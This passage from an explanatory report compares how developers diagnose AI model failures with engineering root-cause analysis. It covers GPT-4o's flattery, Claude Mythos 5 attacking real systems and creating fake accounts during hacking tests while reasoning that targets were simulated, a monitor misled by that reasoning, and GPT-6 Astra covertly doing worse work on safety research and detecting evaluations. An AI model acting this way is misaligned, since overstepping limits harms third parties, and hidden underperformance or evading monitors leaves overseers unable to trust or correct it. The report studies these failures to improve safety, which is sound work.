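Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the activations across the answer. Some readings described the chocolate as an instance of a known bias in reward models. The SAE, which the researchers had trained on the same general text as the NLA, had features for individual habits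 but none for the idea that connected them.

This is a large improvement over almost never succeeding, but an agent with an NLA still failed about seven times out of eight. Ten independent attempts at a 12% success rate would include at least one success about 72% of the time. A developer would then have to work out which of the ten reports was correct. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, and did not help them find significantly more of those habits.

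Agents that could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents about reward models, unexpectedly did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with the full data tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and looked there. Those with only the first part often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA raised the success rate of agents with the full data, but not of those with only the first part.

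Two features of the experiment may have favoured the NLA. The researchers found that an earlier version of the grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights had already learned from the invented documents, although its training as a verbalizer did not include them. Some of what it wrote about reward models may therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can use the clue either way, but someone trying to locate an internal cause needs to know its source, because information from the verbalizer's weights does not show what the audited model was computing when it added the chocolate.

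The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits, but never the reward models behind them. The researchers tried the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model biases there. An investigator facing an unfamiliar fault would not know in advance which layer to read.

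## Real incidents whose causes developers tried to find

Anthropic noticed the language switching while still training Claude Opus 4.6. Other faults became known only after a model had been released to the public or had gained unauthorized access to computers. In the earliest of these cases, OpenAI explained the failure without looking inside the model.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

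On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, the company published another explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The programmer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

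During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each of the model's answers, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably increased the flattery further, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

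An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose training adds up two scores, with a weight *w* on user feedback:

$$\text{reward} = (1 - w) \times \text{main score} + w \times \text{feedback score}$$

For example, a frank answer might have a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.4, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The total score gives the feedback score a weight of *w* and the main score a weight of 1 − *w*. When *w* is 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. If *w* starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2, a developer who tests them one at a time will approve both, because the frank answer still scores higher in each test. Together, the changes make the flattering answer score higher.

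Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability, behaviour and safety, had experts talk to the model, and let a small number of users try it. The behaviour tests looked good and the users liked the update, but some of the experts felt that something was slightly off. None of the checks measured flattery, just as nobody had written a test that would have caught the Pentium's fault. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

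By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had gone wrong. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback undid every change in the update at once, including the improvements, so it shows that the update caused the fault but not which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the feedback reward. The diagnosis passes only the reproduction test, since the fault persisted for as long as the update was in use.

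OpenAI's explanation covered the training rewards and the review process, but not what had changed inside the model. OpenAI still traced the failure further back than most of the investigations that did look inside a model, to an organisational cause, its decision to trust favourable numbers over its testers' doubts. It added tests for flattery and decided that behavioural problems could block a release.

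### Claude models on the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. According to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The company later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

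In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to get into the company's database.

In September, Anthropic published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which names the configuration error as the proximate cause. The error passes NASA's check, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the internet connection does not explain why a model that was supposed to respect limits attacked third parties once it could reach them.

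Anthropic changed its explanation of why Claude attacked real targets. In July it said that Claude seemed to have done so because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 was reckless and that its reasoning was biased, in that it interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

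The best evidence for the bias comes from comparing what Mythos 5 said during the incident with how fresh copies of it judged the same outputs. Anthropic showed the copies each output the model had received, one at a time and without the history, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had followed about 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real.

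The researchers then edited the transcript and let the model continue from that point. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When they stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped using the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated one.

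A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its turn, and in 40% if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

The same method gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic studied closely. Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning had identified the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%. An unnamed research model stopped in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that it was simulated. The open connection therefore exposed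 at least two different faults. Opus 4.7 did not check whether it had permission, and Mythos 5 largely disregarded whether the situation was real, which determined whether the research model stopped.

### What reading the activations added

Anthropic also used two tools to compare the models' activations with what the models wrote. One was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which it had used on the language switching. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text.

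When Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in comparable text. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of those (19%) the NLA's readings indicated that the environment was real. The readings also repeatedly described the model as making excuses in 103 (4%) of 2,430 later answers in which it called its actions harmless.

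Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It points out that a reading such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The 19% has a similar problem. In one published example, Mythos 5 had reached a genuine payment page, so the reading that called it a real payment page may only describe the page. The 19% also has no control figure, unlike the result from the template lens.

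Anthropic did make such a comparison for the research model. It found signs of excuses in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable sign of them in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference may not mean much, because the second group had at most 15 answers if they all came from the same question as the first. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no signs about half the time.

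None of this work changed anything inside a model. Anthropic could have steered against whatever represents "this is simulated" and checked whether Mythos 5 then stopped. Its more informative results came from editing text and rerunning the model, which requires no access to activations. Anthropic says researchers have the most experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so it still trusts them more than either of these approaches.

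### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then tried to find out how Mythos 5 had learned to reason this way. The company wrote 12 scenarios that tended to bring out biased reasoning and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.6 respectively.

However, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this scale, averaging slightly more than 4.5. Yet in Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, they took a severely harmful action in 22% and 39% of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, cannot be the whole reason Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its predecessors.

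The training records contained milder versions of the same habit. Classifiers flagged them in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts at tasks early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. Most of the flagged attempts included an argument that a shortcut was technically within the rules or that the tests would not detect it. In about 0.025% of attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour because a website or program was only simulated. Many of these cases came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and the settings were in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulated settings may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

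Neither habit became more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that its training directly rewarded them. However, a habit can become rarer in ordinary training tasks and still appear in a very long hacking task unlike any of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how closely the mild and severe forms of these habits are related.

One comparison came closer to testing a training cause. Anthropic had prepared a few impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company compared two continuations of training from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. The checkpoint scored 5.2 for biased reasoning, the released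 Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and a version trained with a broader set of impossible tasks scored 2.8.

Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake that probably made the model worse. But the bias was already present at the checkpoint, before the two versions separated, and the extra tasks only reduced it. In NASA's terms, omitting them was a contributing factor. The bias came from something earlier in training, and Anthropic writes that it could not identify a single root cause.

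The developers traced the set-up error to a human misunderstanding, but they traced the model's conduct only as far as a pattern in its reasoning and one contributing factor in training. Their diagnosis of the conduct passes only the reproduction test.

The bias also affects anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions without the reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

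### Two investigations of the same test

Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The change was never merged, and AISI has found no evidence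 of real harm.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes the set-up also contributed here, because wrongly configured tasks with no apparent solution pushed the models towards more creative and more transgressive approaches. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute has also restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. Like Coe's workaround for the Pentium, these measures protect people from the fault but leave it in the model.

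On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affecting real people and organisations, and examines one of them in depth. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", which judges the conduct but does not explain its cause.

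*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's analysis, which draws on the model's actions, written reasoning and answers to questions but does not examine its internals. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the situation.

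With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Anthropic's experiments on the earlier incident had shown much the same thing. Facts about who would be harmed changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions, while explicit instructions changed its actions. The two groups had discussed their findings with each other, so their agreement is not fully independent, but they studied different incidents and used different edits.

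AISI describes Mythos 5's thinking as a form of motivated reasoning. The model often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers include such instructions in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of the other models they compared. Every error favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

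The one-sidedness of the errors is good evidence of a bias but weaker evidence of a motive. A model trained mostly in simulations might expect one everywhere, as Anthropic suggested, and its errors would then all point in the same direction whether or not they helped it finish a task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the model a task that it can finish only if the world is real. If the model reasons from its motives, it should start finding reasons to think the world is real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model complete its tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training.

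### Why the newer models behave better

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table compares its results with Anthropic's September figures. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, so Anthropic's figures should be higher.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action (%) | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code (%) |
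|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the worst and its successors much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had argued for training in September, based mainly on a comparison of the two continuations of Mythos 5. AISI stops short of offering a rival explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models suspect much more often that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

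The reasons the models gave for holding back slightly support Anthropic's view. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested might well cite harm or scope too.

Anthropic's retraining result does not settle the matter either. Its extra training tasks reward a model for giving up when the only way forward breaks the rules, and the tests put models in nearly the same position, so the training could teach either caution or recognition of the situation. Researchers might be able to tell which by finding the features that represent the suspicion of being tested, ablating them in Mythos 5.1 and checking whether the attacks come back. Järviniemi and colleagues report no such experiment. Their explanation of the incident goes no deeper than the model's reasoning,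 and it passes one of the six tests, reproduction.

### Worse work on safety research

In the next incident, OpenAI staff saw GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. Its responses did not disclose that its work was worse. OpenAI described its investigation that November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

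Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Since the tasks were matched, the stated purpose probably caused most of Astra's gap.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble a person too, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. As with GPT-2's feature 17,491, the association does not show that the doubts caused the poor work.

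The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. That stage of training includes a great many tasks and rewards, so the explanation remains broad, and the diagnosis passes only the reproduction test. A promising next step could be to compare versions of the model from before and after the gap opened, since the same kind of comparison led Wang and colleagues to the toxic persona feature.

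OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI had already reported in Astra's system card that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when instructed to, and had stressed the need for auditing methods that don't rely on that reasoning alone. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did and can detect when it is being evaluated. At AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident because it too often detected that its surroundings were simulated. In their 100 exercises, it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated.

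## How reliable the diagnoses are compared with engineering practice

The table shows how each diagnosis did on the six tests, with the Pentium diagnosis first for comparison. "Partly" means the evidence meets some of a test's requirements. "Not tried" includes tests that could not be run because there was no repair.

| Failure | Reproduction | Location | Isolated change | Preservation | Origin | No return |
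|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division bug | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gender in the profession classifier | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not tried |
| Haiku's wrong answers after a harmful request | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Partly | Not tried |
| GPT-2's errors on sentences about keys | Passed | Failed | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
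| Missed medical hazards | Passed | Failed | Failed | Partly | Not tried | Not tried |
| Ordinary benchmark failures | Passed | Partly | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Facts edited with ROME | Passed | Failed | Partly | Passed | Not tried | Failed |
| Broad misbehaviour (toxic persona) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Partly | Passed | Not tried |
| Hidden objective | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Passed | Not tried |
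| Answers in the wrong language | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Not tried | Passed | Not tried |
| Misreported tool output | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Passed | Not tried | Not tried | Failed | Partly | Not tried |
| Mythos 5's attacks (Anthropic's analysis) | Passed | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Partly | Failed |
| Mythos 5's attacks (UK AISI's analysis) | Passed | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Partly |
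| Astra's poor work on safety research | Passed | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Partly | Not tried |

A probable cause counts as a pass for origin, both for the Pentium and for the language switching. The ROME row describes a single edit.

Researchers reproduced the failure in all 14 machine learning cases but clearly located a cause in only six. They traced four of those six causes to training, but three of the four faults were not accidental. The researchers who studied the gender classifier and the toxic persona had chosen the bad data themselves. The auditors of the hidden objective had to find the documents responsible, but Anthropic had written those documents to plant the fault. The language switching is the only accidental fault that researchers both located inside a model and traced to its training data.

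No accidental fault passed both the isolated-change test and the origin test. Anthropic could restore most of Haiku's right answers by steering one feature, but knew only that the fault appeared sometime after the base model was trained. In the language-switching case, it found suspicious training data but did not report changing anything inside the model. The three planted faults passed four or five of the six tests, and no other case passed more than three. Part of this gap comes from the origin test, since researchers who plant a fault usually know where it came from. On the other five tests, the planted faults passed three or four and the Haiku fault passed three.

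The machine learning cases did worst at showing that the failure did not return after the fix. None passed this test, and 11 did not include it. ROME's edits often failed once models had to answer questions normally. Anthropic and AISI both tested newer models instead of a repaired version of Mythos 5. Anthropic still saw severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. AISI's figures were much lower, but that may be partly because the models recognised the test.

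The untested repairs may not last. When researchers checked whether a failure had returned after ordinary retraining, they often found that it had. GPT-4o misbehaved again on prompts that resembled the insecure code it was trained on, and many models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge still had it.

### Explanations from networks that have learned nothing

Even the diagnoses that pass on location depend on tools that can mislead. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for that.

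*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of neural networks has a similar problem, because its methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised. At every layer, the probes on the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin but did not score significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

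This is possible because a network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives. A probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even if the network has learned nothing about reviews.

The remedy that the paper proposes is to run the same analysis on randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of randomised networks}}$$

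A small *p* means that a network without the learned computation would rarely produce such a good result. If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three out of 100 match it, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.040.

Some results pass the test. When the researchers probed BERT for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. When they probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, much of the information was already in the embeddings, but the last layers added to it. Instead of randomising all the weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a version of the model from early in training. Several of these comparisons need at most one extra run of the model.

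In the medical study by Basu and colleagues, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, but even the worst layer, near the start of the model, gave 95.4%. Much of the signal may therefore lie in the wording of the messages. Probing a randomised copy of Qwen would show how much Qwen's own computation adds.

A diagnosis that passes the isolated-change test is less vulnerable to this problem, because a random network has no particular failure to remove. For such a diagnosis, a more useful comparison is to change the same number of randomly chosen features, as Marks and colleagues did with the gender classifier.

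A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Its smallest example is a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting either part to zero does not change the output, because the other part still supplies the answer. A researcher looking for the smallest mechanism that explains the behaviour could choose A alone or B alone, and preferring simple explanations does not help to choose between them.

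Inserting values from other inputs does help. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1, so A must matter. The same experiment on B shows that B matters too. Only an explanation that includes both parts fits all the results. Ablation alone could therefore rule out a real cause that inserting values would catch. The paper acknowledges that in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

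The paper considers the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, were already statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims only to find ideas worth testing.

### How much SAE features depend on chance

A similar comparison with random networks casts doubt on the descriptions given to SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, then tested how well each description identified the words on which its feature was active. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies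 often scored about as well as those from the trained models.

In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represented more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer. A descriptive feature name such as "cryptographic keys" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. The evidence is stronger when the feature responds to many different expressions of the same idea.

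The features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 30% of their features for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and 42% for a small Pythia model. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Two investigators using different SAEs could therefore blame different features for the same failure.

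Later work makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, and much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Many of the unstable features responded only to word fragments or punctuation.

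Unstable features also tend to cover the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, even when the individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The closest match between the two sets has a cosine similarity of 2/3, so by the 0.7 rule they share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so removing all three directions in either set removes the same information. A repair that ablates a whole group of related features, as in the gender classifier, may therefore be easier to repeat than a diagnosis that names one feature. An investigator could also train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. The dictionaries Gerasimov and colleagues built this way reconstructed the activations about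 as well as before.

A feature that every SAE misses is a more serious problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although those SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, so they may be least useful for a rare failure that depends on a rare feature.

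Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real models with SAEs whose directions or activation patterns they had kept at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One type of restricted SAE could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees during training, so not all of them were truly random. Even so, good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the units that a model uses.

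### Google DeepMind's practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests with and without certain jailbreaks, then tested the probes on different data with new jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to help because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

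Instead, an ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the real activations, so the SAE had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

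The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. SAEs had helped it notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that SAEs have no consistent advantage in probing, and that simpler methods detect such accidental patterns about as well. A related post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, still calls work on more ambitious versions of SAEs reasonable, but warns against believing that the current ones are great.

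*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) reported a more favourable result. It used SAE features to match mathematical statements written in different proof languages, giving more weight to rare features, as a search engine does with rare words. This method beat every other in the main comparison. Without the weighting, SAE features did worse than the ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the ordinary activations on every task, so the learned features also contributed.

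Matching statements and detecting harmful requests are different tasks from finding the cause of a failure. An investigator who tests each suspected feature can work with a mediocre dictionary, because a wrong suspicion takes time to rule out but need not lead to a wrong diagnosis. Lost information is harder to deal with, because testing the listed features will not reveal a cause that the dictionary leaves out. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

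### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

The Pentium case makes engineering look better than it usually is, because few investigations end so neatly. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened after a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that there were two lenses in the operating room and that the staff's double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital selected the lens, as the protocol required, but picked the wrong one and put it in another patient's eye.

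The investigators had found plausible causes, but the failure recurred after their repair. None of the measures the article lists would have kept a second lens out of the room.

Peerally and colleagues think such outcomes are common in health care. Hospitals usually give investigations to local staff, who have to finish within 60 days in the UK or 45 in the US, and who may stop at a cause that suits everyone involved. Hospitals carry out 45% to 70% of the recommended actions, depending on the estimate. Many of those actions are weak, such as reminders, and leave badly designed equipment or procedures in place. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* likewise reports that these investigations most often led to training and policy reinforcement, and rarely to redesign. A review of investigations in community mental health services, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*,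 cites work that found they rarely identify root causes.

Fine-tuning a model after a failure is somewhat like retraining staff after an accident. Both target the unwanted behaviour directly and may leave the conditions that produced it unchanged.

Peerally and colleagues argue that health care borrowed root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power without the specialist investigators who make it work there. If so, its record in hospitals does not show that it fails everywhere. AI companies could repeat health care's mistake, because they can quickly copy the form of an engineering investigation but may not have people with the necessary skills or the independence to report an unwelcome cause.

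### Tools that point to the faulty line

Software engineering is a closer comparison, because programmers have had automatic tools for locating faults for decades. One common kind compares a program's failed and successful runs, and ranks its statements by how strongly they are associated with failure. This resembles ranking a model's features by how much more active they are when the model fails.

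In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave such a tool to 34 graduate students in software engineering. The students had to find one fault in a version of Tetris and another in a program that reads structured text files, each a few thousand lines long. The tool helped the more experienced programmers find the fault faster on the easier task, but it gave them no benefit on the harder one, where the researchers had expected it to help most.

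Most participants searched the ranked list for statements that fitted their own idea of what was wrong, rather than working down it in order. Parnin and Orso point out that understanding a fault usually takes more than seeing the faulty statement. Programmers also need to do things like follow how parts of the program depend on each other and run it again with different inputs. Earlier evaluations had counted a tool as better if it ranked the faulty statement higher, on the assumption that a programmer who saw the statement would immediately recognise the fault.

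The study was small and covered only two faults, and other tools have done better. Parnin and Orso describe one called Whyline, which lets a programmer click part of the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. Whyline then shows the statements responsible, which the programmer can ask about in turn. In a study with 20 participants and a program of 150,000 lines, people using Whyline finished twice as fast as people using an ordinary debugger.

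AuditBench had the same difficulty with its AI auditor, which sometimes failed to use good evidence from an SAE. Researchers usually judge an attribution method by whether it ranks the right feature near the top of its list. That doesn't test whether a person or an agent can then work out what is wrong, and the software studies suggest that they may manage this less often than hoped.

### What engineers can still rely on

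Programmers and chip designers have several advantages over machine learning researchers, however well either group investigates. The most basic is a written design. Researchers who guess the purpose of a feature in GPT-4o have no independent record to check their guess against.

Engineers also build systems from parts they can change separately, such as the cells of the Pentium's table, whereas one ROME edit can spoil another. Parts of a program can also affect each other in ways its author didn't foresee, but programmers can usually see where one part calls another.

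Machine learning partly shares the advantage of exact replay, since researchers can rerun a model with the same input and random choices, whereas a hospital cannot repeat an operation. Replay is harder when a model acts on the outside world, because researchers then have to simulate that world. In normal use, models also choose their words partly at random, so a repair may change only how often a failure happens, and researchers need many runs to tell whether a small change is real.

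When programmers fix a fault, they commonly add a regression test, which checks every later version for the same fault. A few well-chosen divisions can do this for the Pentium, because they can reach all five faulty cells. OpenAI added tests for flattery after the GPT-4o update, and these should catch an obvious repeat. But a model can pass on the test questions and still fail on others, as GPT-4o did after its training on insecure code. Unlike a Pentium, a model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, and Astra often detects that its surroundings are simulated.

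## Whether diagnosis can keep up with large models and many failures

Investigators have looked inside very large models for the causes of a few faults, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. A developer with hundreds of unexplained faults would need to do this routinely. Whether that is feasible depends on the resources needed to examine a large model, how much of the model's computation the methods explain, and how many failures people or AI agents can investigate.

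### The cost of looking inside

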